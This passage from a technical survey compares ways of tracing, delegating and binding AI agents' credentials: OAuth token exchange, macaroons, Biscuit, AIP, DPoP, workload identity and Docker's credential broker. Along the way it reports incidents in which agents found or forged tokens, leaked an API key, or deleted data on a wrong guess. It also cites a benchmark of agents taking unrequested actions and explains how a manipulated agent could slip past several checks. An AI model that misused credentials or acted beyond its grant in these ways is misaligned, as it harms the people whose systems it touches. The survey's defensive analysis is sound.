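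Writing for the company TRM Labs, Bhinder (2026) takes nearly the opposite position in *Never Give an AI Agent a Credential*. He argues that sandboxing and egress controls are worthwhile but don't matter once an agent can read an API key. This is too strong, because the agent can only use the key if it can reach a service that accepts it, and an egress allowlist limits which services it can reach. He is right about keys for services on the allowlist, since isolation doesn't stop the agent from using those.

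The objection therefore holds for keys to services that an agent can't reach, directly or indirectly. It is much weaker for internal services. An SL5 network may span several physical locations, and a stray administrator password for a machine inside it would work without any outside connection. The objection also doesn't help most working agents, which need a code host or a ticket system to be useful. For the agent in the toy example, N has three members, and the stray key k opens one of them.

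Strict isolation protects a credential only while it stays inside the isolated environment. An agent with no network access still produces output, such as a report or a code change, and may copy a key into it. If an agent with wider access later reads that output, it will have the key and may be able to use it.

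## How a token can record who delegated it

We can trace how authority reached an agent only if someone records each hand-off as it happens. The token itself can carry that record. Suppose Alice lets a coding agent read and write files in a repository called "shop", where a test is failing. The coding agent asks a second agent, the test agent, to find out why the test fails, which only requires reading files. The test agent then requests files from the code host, the service that stores the repository.

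If the coding agent copies its token to the test agent, the test agent's requests carry every permission Alice granted, and nothing in them shows the host that a second agent sent them. The test agent could overwrite files, although its task doesn't require that. A better token would name both agents and permit only reading.

### Token exchange and the actor claim

OAuth can produce such a token through token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define in *RFC 8693*, a proposed standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). An agent sends the authorization server a token and receives a new one. In the on-behalf-of flow that Otsuka and colleagues describe, the agent presents its own client credential together with the user's token, and the server names the user and the agent in separate claims. After the coding agent and then the test agent have each made an exchange, the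 test agent's token could contain these claims:

```
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "shop:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "test-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "coding-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The top-level "sub" (subject) claim names Alice, whose authority the token represents. The outer "act" (actor) claim names the test agent, which is using the token now. The "act" claim nested inside it names the coding agent, which acted for Alice earlier. If the test agent delegated to a third agent, that agent would become the outermost actor and the other two would each move one level down.

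The standard also allows impersonation, where the new token has no actor claim and its holder appears to be Alice. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) is a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity. It calls for delegation to replace impersonation so that services can tell agents from their users.

Under RFC 8693, a service must base its access decision only on the top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors, listed in the nested claim, are "informational only". The code host can therefore refuse the request because the test agent, the current actor, isn't trusted, but not because the coding agent isn't. This keeps decisions simple, since the host doesn't have to evaluate every agent that handled the task. But if Alice's company discovers that an attacker controls the coding agent, a host that follows the rule will still accept tokens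 that list it as an earlier actor. The authorization server would have to refuse further exchanges, or somebody would have to revoke the tokens.

Only the authorization server signs the token, not the agents that took each step, so the nested history is the server's record of what happened. If the server mistakenly combined tokens from two unrelated tasks, it would sign a history that never took place, and the host couldn't detect the error. The standard also leaves smaller questions open, such as whether the server should keep or merge duplicate entries when an agent appears twice in the nested claim after making two exchanges in a row.

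The nested claim in token exchange records the original chain, although a server may omit the claim and a service may not act on it. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), which proposes a different kind of token, therefore overstates the problem in claiming that token exchange leaves no record of that chain. Prakash is right that only the authorization server can narrow a token's scope. The coding agent therefore has to involve the server in every hand-off, even one that only removes permissions.

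### Macaroons and their chain of signatures

In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) designed a token that its holder can restrict without contacting anyone. It relies on HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a secret key and a message. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but it is infeasible to produce the right code for a new message without the key, or to work out the key from the code.

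Suppose the code host issues macaroons. It has a secret root key K, and it gives each new token an identifier from which it can later find K. The first signature is

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier).

The host then adds a caveat, a condition that every request must meet, and signs it with the previous signature as the key. Each further caveat works the same way:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "repository = shop")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation = read")

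A macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats in order and only the last signature. The host gives the coding agent the macaroon that ends in s₁. The coding agent adds the second caveat itself, computes s₂, and sends the test agent a macaroon that ends in s₂. When the test agent presents it, the host finds K, recomputes the three signatures in turn and compares the last one with the signature in the macaroon. It then checks the request against both caveats.

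The test agent can't remove the restriction to reading because it would need s₁, which its macaroon doesn't contain and which it can't work out from s₂. It can't recompute s₁ from the identifier either, because it doesn't have K. If it changes the wording of a caveat, the signatures no longer match. Adding the caveat "operation = write" wouldn't help, because a request must satisfy every caveat and no request could satisfy both that one and the restriction to reading. The coding agent still has the broader macaroon, though, and could pass that on as well.

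A caveat can also require proof from another service. In an example from Birgisson and colleagues, the owner of a private image emails a link that works only for members of a group kept by an unrelated service. Each recipient must first get fresh proof of membership from that service. Alice's company could use such a caveat to require its own audit service to approve each request to the code host, which would give the company a log of when the token was used.

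The weakness is that anyone who can check a macaroon can also forge one. Checking requires K, and anyone who has K can compute HMAC(K, identifier) and stop there, which produces a valid token with no restrictions. The host issues tokens with the same calculation, so the forged token would be indistinguishable from a real one. For example, the verification routine in *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, a post by the hosting company Fly.io, looks up the original key, repeats the chain of HMACs, and does little else.

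This hardly matters if the code host is the only verifier, since it already controls the repository. But if Alice's company wants an outside auditor or a second service to check the same tokens, the host would have to give each of them the power to create new ones. Birgisson and colleagues call this a clear disadvantage and outline a variant that uses public keys.

A macaroon is also incomplete as a provenance record because it lists the restrictions but not who added them. The coding agent could write its name in a caveat, but any holder of the token could have written the same text. The host can be sure that nobody has widened the authority since it issued the token, but it has almost no information about which agents have held the token.

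### Biscuit and public-key signatures

Biscuit is a token format that, like the macaroon, lets a holder narrow a token, but it uses public-key signatures instead of a shared root key. The issuer signs the token's first block with a private key, and a holder can append blocks that restrict the token. An auditor needs only the public key to check the token. That key can't create signatures, so someone who broke into the auditor's computer still couldn't forge Alice's grant.

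Biscuit also uses a more expressive language for restrictions, Datalog, whose rules can combine several conditions. But Biscuit is only a token format. As Prakash points out, it defines no standard way to look up an agent's identity, so two organizations that both use Biscuit may be unable to interpret each other's tokens.

### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), published in March 2026, adds that missing layer. Its invocation-bound capability tokens combine the identities of the parties, their permissions and a record of the outcome. A single hand-off uses an ordinary signed JWT, and a longer chain uses a Biscuit token with three kinds of block. Alice's task might produce this one:

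| Block | Who signs it | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Alice's system | The coding agent may read and write in "shop", spend up to $5 and allow at most three delegations; the grant expires in 30 minutes |
| Delegation | The coding agent | The test agent may only read and may spend up to 50 cents; purpose: "find out why the test fails" |
| Completion (optional) | The test agent | The task is complete; a hash (digital fingerprint) of the result; the cost was 3 cents |

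A long-lived agent gets a name under a web domain, where its operator publishes a document containing the agent's public keys. A short-lived agent can use its public key as its name. The coding agent could create the test agent with such a key and give it a token that expires within minutes.

When the test agent calls a tool, the server verifies the token in these steps:

1. It extracts the token from the request and works out which format it has.
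2. It looks up the identity document of the party that signed the authority block and takes the public key from it.
3. It checks the signatures on all the blocks.
4. It checks that the requested tool is within every block's scope, that the budget is valid, that the chain is not too long and that the token has not expired.
5. It rejects the token if any delegation lacks a stated purpose.
6. It passes the verified identity on to the tool.

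In the worked example, Prakash mentions looking up only the first signer's key. To be sure that the coding agent signed the delegation block, the server would also have to link that block's signature to the coding agent's published key, and Prakash doesn't explain how it does so. Without that link, the coding agent's name would be no more reliable than a name in a macaroon's caveat.

The paper describes narrowing as a cryptographic guarantee, but the signatures protect only the text of the blocks. A server still has to compare the blocks' scopes, and one that skipped this step could accept a block that gave the test agent a broader scope than the coding agent had. Prakash acknowledges in the threat model that the protocol can't force a server to do its checks. The budget also limits each token separately, with no running total. The coding agent could give 20 helpers budgets of 50 cents each,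 and every token would pass even though together they permit twice what Alice allowed.

The cryptography takes very little time. Verifying a JWT took 0.049 milliseconds in the Rust implementation and 0.189 in Python. Each block in a chain added 340 to 380 bytes, and a token with five delegations took less than a millisecond to verify. In a test where one agent delegated to another using Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP accounted for 2.35 of about 2,749 milliseconds, or 0.086%. That test had ten runs. All the experiments ran on one machine, so the figures don't include the delay of fetching an identity document from another organization's server.

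Prakash also made 100 attempts at each of six attacks:

| Attack | AIP | Plain signed JWT |
|---|---|---|
| The agent calls a tool outside its scope | Rejected | Rejected |
| The agent delegates again after reaching the limit | Rejected | Accepted |
| The agent presents a token one minute after it expired | Rejected | Rejected |
| The signature comes from an unrelated key | Rejected | Rejected |
| A delegation has no stated purpose | Rejected | Accepted |
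| Someone has changed a character in the token | Rejected | Rejected |

The perfect score, 600 out of 600, is evidence that the software applies AIP's rules, but not much evidence of how AIP would fare against a determined attacker, because repeating a fixed check 100 times adds hardly any information. The two attacks that only AIP stopped break rules that a plain JWT doesn't have. An agent could get past the rule about purposes by writing something meaningless. None of the six attacks used a stolen token that was still valid, and Prakash acknowledges that the token alone can't stop someone replaying it before it expires.

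### Narrowing across organizations

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* puts the idea behind all of these designs in a formula. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), each delegating party signs its own step, and the authority at the end of the chain is the intersection of the permissions granted along it:

A = C₀ ∩ C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

Here C₀ is what Alice granted, and each later C is what the next party passed on. If Alice grants reading and writing, and the coding agent's block lists reading and deleting, the test agent can only read. Listing deletion has no effect because Alice didn't grant it.

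This intersection limits only what the agent can do with that one chain, although the paper presents it as the limit on any agent's authority. If the test agent also finds a stray key in the repository, requests made with that key carry no chain. A record of delegation therefore helps most where the service refuses credentials that lack one, as AIP lets a server do.

Computing the intersection is also difficult. Otsuka and colleagues find that no production-ready standard traces authority through several agents in a way that every service along the chain can verify. They say this is because no widely deployed token format carries an explicit chain that services can check cryptographically, and because services have no shared vocabulary for comparing scopes. If Alice's company writes "shop:read" and the test agent's operator writes "contents:view", software can't determine whether the second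 is narrower than the first unless somebody has defined how the terms relate.

South's paper similarly concludes that OAuth works well when one organization controls the systems and the agent works while the user waits, but may fall short when agents cross organizational boundaries or act autonomously for long periods. It also warns that agents that start other agents create complex chains "without clear scope attenuation mechanisms" (attenuation means narrowing).

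The chain may also end before it reaches the service that holds the data. If the test agent contacts the code host through an MCP server, that server must make its own request to the host. South notes that MCP has not fully standardized how the server should authenticate to the host, so developers often build their own solutions. If the server uses its own key, the request won't identify Alice or the agents. Otsuka and colleagues add that an agent that has authenticated to an MCP server gains access to every tool the server offers, with no separate check for each. The read-only restriction would then have no effect unless the server enforced it.

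### Where the IETF drafts stand

Several proposals would let services rely on the nested actor claim, but as of mid-2026 they were Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit and which expire after six months unless renewed. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to Alice's case. It points out that RFC 8693 permits nested actors but gives no interoperable rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating the chain from one exchange to the next.

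Their draft defines six profiles, some for "declared" chains and others for "verified" ones. The profiles also differ in how much of the chain they disclose. Partial disclosure could be useful to Alice's company, which may not want to reveal to every outside service which agents it uses. But a service that sees only the current actor can't independently determine who delegated to that actor. Prasad and colleagues addressed an April version to an IETF working group on digital credentials. The June version, dated June 15, is labelled for the OAuth group and expires on December 17, 2026.

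*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a more basic problem, which is that different kinds of OAuth token have no common way to represent a delegated actor and no standard way to classify it. In the example, the code host might receive a token that names "test-agent" and have to guess whether that is a person, a service or an AI agent. The draft is dated April 30, 2026, and expires on November 1.

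Other drafts cover only part of the problem. Prakash's survey describes Transaction Tokens for Agents, which carry the original user's identity between services within one trust domain but define no way to narrow scope. Agentic JWT adds claims about agents, but a holder can't narrow a JWT without obtaining or creating a new one. AIMS, the most general draft, combines existing standards into a model for authenticating agents. Its security considerations section still read "TODO Security" when Prakash and Otsuka et al. examined it in spring 2026.

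### What a valid chain proves

Even if these drafts become standards, a chain whose signatures all verify shows only that whoever controlled each signing key authorized the next party named in the chain. In a token exchange, it shows only that the authorization server recorded those authorizations. That would still have helped answer many of the questions about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, where agents shared accounts and chose their own names. But Alice would want to know several things that the chain doesn't show.

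She would want to know, for example, whether the test agent is the one using the token. Neither a chain nor the signature on a single JWT can show that someone has copied the token. AIP names the test agent as the recipient, but this prevents a thief from using the token only if the host also requires proof of possession.

The chain also doesn't show that Alice understood what she approved. South expects that as agents multiply, users will face thousands of authorization requests and start approving them by reflex. Clicking a button for a named permission shows fairly clearly what the user meant to allow, but agents also take instructions from speech, images and forwarded emails, and have to infer how much authority the user meant to give. A grant can also exceed the request. In the worked example in Prakash's paper, a user asks for research on a topic, and the user's system signs a grant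 that covers both searching and email. The agent that does the research receives only the search permission, but the first agent keeps both.

A single subject claim works poorly when several people instruct the agent. If Alice and two colleagues direct the coding agent in a shared chat channel, and each has different permissions in the repository, it is unclear whom the claim should name. According to South, no popular protocol supports agents shared in this way.

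The chain also doesn't show why an agent delegated. A coding agent that has become a confused deputy signs its delegations with the same genuine key. AIP would record a purpose, but the coding agent writes that purpose itself. An agent can also do things nobody asked for while staying within its permissions. In a benchmark of about 7,500 runs described by Rashidi, the rate of unrequested actions in Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the experimenters removed an explicit statement of authorized scope from the prompt. A token with the right scope would have limited which of those actions a service accepted, but the agent's behaviour within that scope depended on the wording of the task.

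All of this depends on the signing keys being safe. An intruder with the coding agent's private key can sign new delegations in its name, and one with the issuer's key can create whole chains, much as agents forged administrator tokens in July 2026. AIP relies mainly on tokens expiring in less than an hour rather than on revocation, but expiry doesn't stop a thief who can sign new tokens.

An agent may also change after someone has delegated to it. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, describes an agent that is certified to write code and run tests, and later installs a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its credentials remain valid, although the person who approved them never considered an agent that could browse the web. Zhou proposes putting a hash of the agent's full set of tools into its certificate, so that adding a tool invalidates the certificate until a person or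 organization approves it again. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, so a vendor could change what the tool does without invalidating the certificate.

### One unverifiable agent in the chain

Zhou also proves a result that Rashidi accurately summarizes as showing that a single agent whose work nobody can verify undermines verification for every agent after it in the chain. The summary is easy to misread because the theorem is about verifying agents' work, not their signatures. A compromised agent can run a different model from the one it declared and sign the output with its own valid key, and every signature in the chain will still verify.

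Zhou's theorem concerns checking the computation itself. A verifier can do this by rerunning an agent's declared model on the recorded input and comparing the new output with the original. Suppose Alice delegates to a coding agent, which delegates to a test agent, and so on down a chain. Zhou proves that if nobody can check one agent's work in this way, no verifier can trace the output of any later agent back to Alice through a legitimate computation, even if that later agent is fully reproducible.

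Suppose the coding agent's work can't be replayed, so k = 1. The agent may have run a model other than the one it declared and produced an instruction that the declared model would never have written. A verifier can replay the test agent and confirm that it processed this instruction correctly, but can't confirm that the instruction was the right one. The same limit applies to every later agent, because each takes the previous agent's output as its input.

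The result nearly follows from the definitions, since checking how an agent used its input can't verify the input itself. Its practical value depends on how well replay works. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers and found that repeated outputs matched at rates from 0.987 for Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. Zhou therefore recommends placing the most reproducible models in the middle of a chain, where other agents depend on them. In Alice's case, the middle agent would be the coding agent.

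Replay is least reliable for prose, which agents usually use to instruct each other. Zhou sets the pass mark for prose at 0.10 and describes the average match between different providers' models, 0.114, as well below it. The average is actually slightly above it, so a substituted model could pass on this measure alone. The paper recommends combining four measures, partly because no single threshold separates the cases well. Replay also can't detect a successful prompt injection if the malicious text is part of the recorded input, because the declared model may follow it again.

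When a chain must have an unverifiable agent in the middle, Zhou proposes a checkpoint after it, such as a human review, a second execution or hardware attestation. For example, Alice could read the coding agent's instruction before the test agent receives it. She would then be vouching for it herself, whichever model wrote it.

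## Tying a credential to the agent that uses it

A thief can't use a copy of the test agent's token if the authorization server has bound the token to a private key that only the test agent has, and the code host checks that whoever sends a request has that key. Unlike a bearer token, a token bound to a key that can't leave the test agent's machine provides evidence of origin, because every accepted request must have involved that machine.

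### How proof of possession works

Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define a way to bind OAuth tokens to keys. The test agent's software first creates a private key and a matching public key. When it asks the authorization server for a token, it attaches a proof, which is a short message that contains the public key and carries a signature made with the private key. The server checks the signature and writes a fingerprint of the public key (its SHA-256 hash) into the token:

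```
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "shop:read",
  "act": { "sub": "test-agent" },
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint of the test agent's public key" }
}
```

The agent then sends a new proof with each request to the code host. This proof contains the public key, the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The host checks that:

1. the proof's signature matches the public key in the proof;
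2. the fingerprint of that public key matches the one in the token;
3. the hash in the proof matches the token;
4. the method and address match the request;
5. the agent made the proof recently.

The fingerprint doesn't have to be secret, because nobody can feasibly create a second key with the same fingerprint. If someone copies the token, what they can do with it depends on what else they have:

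| What the thief has | What happens at the code host |
|---|---|
| Only the token | The host refuses the request because it has no proof |
| The token and a key pair of the thief's own | The thief can sign a proof, but the host refuses it because the fingerprints differ |
| The token and a proof that the agent has already sent | For seconds or minutes, the thief can send requests with the same method and address, unless the host remembers used proofs |
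| The token and proofs signed in advance | The thief can use them until the token expires, unless the host requires a fresh, unpredictable value in each proof |
| The token and the private key | The thief can do everything the token permits |

Fett and colleagues illustrate the fourth case with a bank employee who signs proofs on a bank computer and later uses them on another machine, bypassing the bank's audit controls. The table applies only to hosts that support DPoP. A host that supports only bearer tokens would probably ignore the fingerprint and accept the copied token.

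Binding a token to a key doesn't show whose key it is, because DPoP lets the caller choose the key and does not authenticate the caller. If OpenAI's package server had bound its year-long tokens to keys, investigators could have linked each token's requests to one key, but not to a known agent, because the server hadn't required callers to identify themselves. An intruder who has stolen the issuer's signing key can also forge a token bound to their own key by writing that key's fingerprint into the token.

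*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, 2020) defines an older method that relies on the encrypted connection instead of separate proofs. On most encrypted connections, only the server presents a certificate, but with mutual TLS the caller also presents one and proves that it has the matching private key. The authorization server writes the certificate's fingerprint into the token, and the code host compares it with the certificate on the connection. A thief who connects with a different certificate gets an error. The host must be set up for this method in advance, because it has to ask for the caller's certificate while setting up the connection, before it has seen the token.

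Agents found 14 Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset. Either method would have made those tokens useless to them, unless the dataset also contained the owners' private keys. Binding would have helped less on Hugging Face's workers, where the agents could run commands. Fett and colleagues note that an attacker who runs code where a client uses its key can keep producing valid proofs while the client is online, even if the key can't be exported.

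### Workload identity and the first password

Before the authorization server gives the test agent a token, it must identify the program requesting it. Traditionally, the program logs in with a password stored in a file, which anyone who can read the file can copy. Moving the agent's secrets into a secret store doesn't solve this, because the agent then needs a credential to open the store. Workload identity removes the need for this first stored password by checking the program's environment instead.

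Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig (2024), in *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture*, define a workload as a running instance of software that executes for a specific purpose. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a set of specifications for naming workloads and giving them short-lived identity documents. SPIRE is its reference implementation. Based on the description by Otsuka and colleagues, Alice's company could use it for the test agent as follows:

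1. An administrator registers a name for the test agent and the conditions that a process must meet to receive it, such as a particular container image and service account.
2. The container starts without any stored password, and the test agent asks a SPIRE program on the same machine for an identity.
3. SPIRE checks properties of the process that is asking, such as its user ID, its service account, the hash of its container image and details of the cloud machine.
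4. If these match the registered conditions, SPIRE issues an identity document, which is either a certificate or a JWT.
5. The agent exchanges the document for access to the secret store and retrieves the secrets it needs. HashiCorp's Vault has accepted these documents directly since version 1.21.

An intruder on the same machine can't simply ask for the test agent's identity, because the intruder's process would fail the check in step 3. The store's log would also link each secret to a workload whose environment SPIRE had checked. The payments company Block runs SPIFFE together with OAuth in production. Otsuka and colleagues take this as evidence that the approach is workable, and it is good evidence of that, but it doesn't show how often the approach prevents misuse.

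The strength of the identity depends on the registered conditions. If the only condition is a user ID, every program that user runs qualifies. This is a particular problem on laptops, where a coding agent usually runs under the developer's own account. Ganesan observes that workload identity systems fit developers' laptops poorly and don't provide for a human who approves what the program does.

### What the WIMSE work adds for agents

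WIMSE is the IETF working group on workload identity across several systems. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), the AIMS draft, applies this work to agents. Kasselman and colleagues come from companies that include OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division and Okta. The draft was an individual submission when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed an early version, but the working group has since adopted it and replaced it with its own version.

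The July 2026 version treats an agent as a workload and requires each one to have exactly one identifier. The agent's credentials must be cryptographically tied to that identifier and must expire. The language model must not have access to any of the agent's credentials, so that a prompt injection can't make it disclose them. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for identifying agents.

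The draft also proposes checking the agent's software and environment whenever the system issues or renews a credential. The evidence might come from secure hardware, software measurements or the platform's records. But the draft doesn't require any particular check, so two companies could follow it and end up with identities of very different strength.

The WIMSE proof token may be the most useful addition for tracing credentials. Mutual TLS identifies only the two ends of one connection. Proxies and gateways often end the caller's connection and open a new one, so a service behind a proxy may receive the proxy's certificate instead of the agent's. With a proof token, the agent uses the key named in its identity token to sign a statement for a particular message. The statement can pass through the proxy intact. The agent can also include in the statement a hash of a second token that describes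 the authorized transaction. The code host could then check that the test agent's identity and Alice's authorization belong to the same request.

Kasselman and colleagues also say that a user's click in an agent's own interface is not enough to authorize an action. The agent has to obtain a matching grant from the authorization server, which leaves a record outside the agent. They admit that the existing protocol for asking a user for approval on a separate device isn't well suited to confirmations in the middle of a task.

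### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, published in November 2026, adapts passkeys for agents. A passkey is a key pair for signing in to one website. The browser, not the user, determines which site a signature is for, so a fake site can't obtain a signature that works on the real one. Agents can't use ordinary passkeys because every sign-in requires a human gesture.

In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the authenticator keeps the agent's private keys in secure hardware and creates a different key for each service. The runtime, which launches the agent and controls its network connections, reads the service's address from the live connection and passes it to the authenticator. The model can request an action but can't choose the address that goes into the signature. If an attacker lured the test agent to a fake code host, the authenticator would have no key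 for that address. The agents in *CredLeakBench* often gave passwords to phishing pages because they rarely compared the page's address with the real service's address.

The agent can use a key only under a mandate, a statement that a named person signs with their passkey. Alice's mandate would contain the fingerprint of the agent's key, the services and actions she permits, whether the agent may delegate, and an expiry time. It would also list the actions that need her approval every time. If the agent asked to publish a package, for example, the authenticator would send a description of that action to her phone. Her signature would cover only that action, so nobody could reuse it for another. After the service checks the agent's signature, the mandate and any approval, it issues a short-lived token and binds it to the agent's key with DPoP.

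The service also receives attestation, which is signed evidence about the hardware or software making the request. Because every manufacturer has its own format, the authenticator converts the evidence into one of four levels:

| Level | Where the keys are | Whether hardware isolates the agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | In a trusted execution environment | Yes, and the service can learn which runtime software is running |
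| 2 | In dedicated secure hardware, such as a security chip | No |
| 1 | In the platform's ordinary key storage, or the agent has only a cloud workload identity | No |
| 0 | In software | No |

For example, a service could require level 2 and human approval to publish a package. Ganesan expects that laptops will typically reach level 2 and that cloud systems with suitable hardware will reach level 3.

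This design answers the four questions about origin unusually well for the credentials it manages. The mandate identifies the person who delegated the authority, and the path is short because the key never leaves the hardware that created it. The authenticator logs every request it signs or refuses, and a hash links each entry to the previous one. Every request carries the latest hash, so the services hold evidence that would expose later changes to the log. An administrator could still stop the authenticator, but doing so would leave a visible gap.

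Ganesan has not built a full version of the system or measured its speed, usability or deployment. The security analysis is informal, and the only results are Ganesan's judgments that the design would have blocked three past incidents and contained two others. These judgments depend on developers getting rid of their old credentials. In the 2025 Nx attack, for example, malicious packages harvested 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. Ganesan counts this attack as blocked because there would be nothing on disk to steal. But a developer who installed the authenticator and left an old GitHub token in a settings file could still lose that token.

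The authenticator also signs only for processes it launched and their descendants, which should exclude malware that got onto the machine separately. But if the agent installs a malicious package, the package's installation script would presumably pass this check because it descends from an approved process. The script could then act as the agent, though the mandate would limit what it could do. Ganesan acknowledges that the check is a software control that an administrator can defeat, and that most desktop operating systems can't attest which process asked for a signature.

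### An identity for a program, not for a run

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish between the identities of a trained model, an agent configured with a prompt and tools, and a workload running on a machine. SPIFFE identifies the workload. In their words, it "authenticates the container and not the content". Two runs of the test agent in the same container could receive different instructions and behave differently, but both would present the same identity to the code host.

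Every message on the first message board on OpenAI's package server came from one shared account. With workload identities, the server could have recorded which test run left each message, provided each run had its own container and its own identity. But if an administrator had registered only an image and a service account, every copy of the container would have matched and received the same name. The copies would normally have different keys, so investigators could have told them apart only if the server had also logged the key.

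In *Workload Authorization Grant*, Carleton (2026), of Anthropic, proposes that platforms hosting many agents for each customer give each agent an identifier that the platform never assigns to another agent. Services would set up trust in the platform's signing keys once, with no further setup for each new agent. Ni and Liu (2026), in *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, also propose independent identities for agents. But if an agent keeps its identifier across many tasks, the identifier won't show which task led to a request. Ganesan's cloud design comes closer to identifying a single run, because each key lasts for only one task.

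Agents are also easy to clone. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies at once, and that nobody can ensure that an instance is unique without tying it to hardware. Copying a container image doesn't copy a key held in a security chip, so hardware can prevent the copy from using the original's credential. But an operator can still register a hundred copies, each with a valid key.

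In case someone does manage to copy a key, Ganesan adds a counter that must rise with every signature. Suppose a thief copies a key when its counter is at 40. If the real agent signs request 41 and the clone then signs its own request 41, the service detects the repeated number and revokes the credential. But if the clone goes first, the service accepts its request and detects a problem only when the real agent sends its next one. In either case, the service can tell from the counter that two copies exist, but not which is genuine.

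*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to verify more than the container. Agents manage their own identifiers, which they register on a blockchain, and must answer a challenge about their current state, such as their context and workload, before another agent deals with them. In tests on an Ethereum test network, delays stayed in the range of seconds and transaction fees below one dollar. These figures show that the system is affordable, but they don't measure how well it would detect an agent manipulated by prompt injection.

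### A valid signature for the wrong request

Proof of possession protects against theft much better than against manipulation. If text in a malicious issue causes the coding agent to delete files in Alice's repository, the agent's software will sign the request with the correct key, and the code host will find the token, proof and identity genuine. The agent is a confused deputy, and binding its credential to a key only makes it more certain which agent acted.

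Binding would have shortened the misuse of METR's stolen API key but might not have prevented it. If the API key had worked only with a private key in the machine's hardware, the attacker who got it from an agent could not have used it elsewhere. However, the attacker could probably still have asked the agents to send requests from the machine itself while METR's dashboard was exposed.

Short credential lifetimes limit the damage from leaked keys, which could otherwise keep working for years. Kasselman and colleagues present expiring credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation, and the system can check the environment again at every renewal. Short lifetimes help less against a fast agent like the one at PocketOS, which did its damage within seconds. A manipulated agent can also renew its credential as long as its container still passes the checks, because a prompt injection changes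 neither the container's image nor its service account.

Kasselman and colleagues also propose that systems alert one another to suspicious activity, and that services must then stop accepting the affected tokens. This could end an attack before the tokens expire, but only after a person or monitoring system notices it.

Requiring approval for individual actions is the stronger response, because it puts a person between the manipulated agent and the service. If deleting a volume at PocketOS had required Crane's approval, he could have refused. The approval prompt would have needed to show that the volume held production data. A description based only on the agent's account could have been wrong, because the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

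People can approve only a limited number of actions, though. Otsuka and colleagues argue that sending approval requests to a user's device can't keep up with autonomous agents. Ganesan would require approval only for actions listed in the mandate, but acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether people would read the prompts carefully. A shorter list also lets a manipulated agent do more without asking. A sensible list would probably contain actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as deleting data or publishing a package. Agents read files too often for a person to approve each read, even though that is how they find stray credentials.

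### Services that accept only API keys

All of these protections require the receiving service to check something beyond the credential itself, and many services don't. Few of the MCP servers in the analysis that Ganesan cites even used OAuth, which issues bearer tokens by default.

Workload identity alone can't tie a credential to the agent that uses it. The test agent can prove its identity to the secret store without a password, but if the store releases a plain API key for an issue tracker, the agent holds an ordinary bearer credential. SPIFFE's identity documents are also bearer credentials when issued as plain JWTs, although their short life limits how long a copy is useful.

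Kasselman and colleagues allow agents to exchange their main credential for a secondary one when an older system requires it. Ganesan's authenticator would obtain such tokens through a broker, keep them away from the model and record the action at level 1 or below. An investigator could see from the lower level that the evidence of origin is weaker. The service would still accept the same credentials, however, so a key that leaked before the operator installed the authenticator would work until someone revoked it.

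## How agent sandboxes keep credentials away from agents, and where that fails

If a service accepts only API keys, an operator can keep the key from the agent by having a credential broker add it to the agent's requests after they leave the sandbox. If METR's researcher had used a broker, the attacker who asked an agent for its API key would have received only a useless placeholder.

### How Docker's broker handles a request

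Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in small virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own operating systems. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes the broker in enough detail to follow a single request. Suppose Alice wants a coding agent to open a pull request on GitHub:

1. Alice stores her GitHub token on her own computer, normally in the operating system's built-in password store.
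2. Docker's software starts the sandbox and gives the agent a placeholder instead of the token.
3. The agent sends GitHub a request that carries the placeholder.
4. A proxy on Alice's computer intercepts the request as it leaves the sandbox and checks whether the destination matches a service that needs a credential.
5. If it does, the proxy looks up the token and writes it into the request's authentication header, the field where GitHub expects a credential. This overwrites whatever the agent put there.
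6. The proxy forwards the request, and GitHub accepts it as Alice's.

The proxy gets its instructions for steps 4 and 5 from a kit, a packaged configuration for an agent. The kit specifies the destinations and the header, and Alice supplies only the token. Docker provides kits for popular agents, and anyone can publish one. When Alice first runs a third-party kit in the current format, the software prompts her to approve the credential and its destinations, and saves her answer in a file. Docker's own kits skip this step because they are "authorized by provenance", which refers to the provenance of the kit, which came with the product, not of the token.

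Alice can answer most questions about the origin of a token in the broker. She knows who issued it and that she delegated it, and its path is short. She can also store a reference to an entry in a password manager or cloud secret store, and the proxy will fetch the value when needed. Unlike a pasted key, the reference records where the value came from.

Tracing a particular use of a secret to a task is harder. By default, every sandbox on Alice's computer shares her stored secrets, so GitHub's records would show the same token for all her agents. Docker also suggests reusing the token that GitHub's command-line tool holds, in which case the requests Alice makes with the tool herself would use the same token as the agent's. Alice could avoid this by creating a new token for each task and restricting it to one sandbox, but she would have to do that by hand.

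### Exceptions in Docker's design

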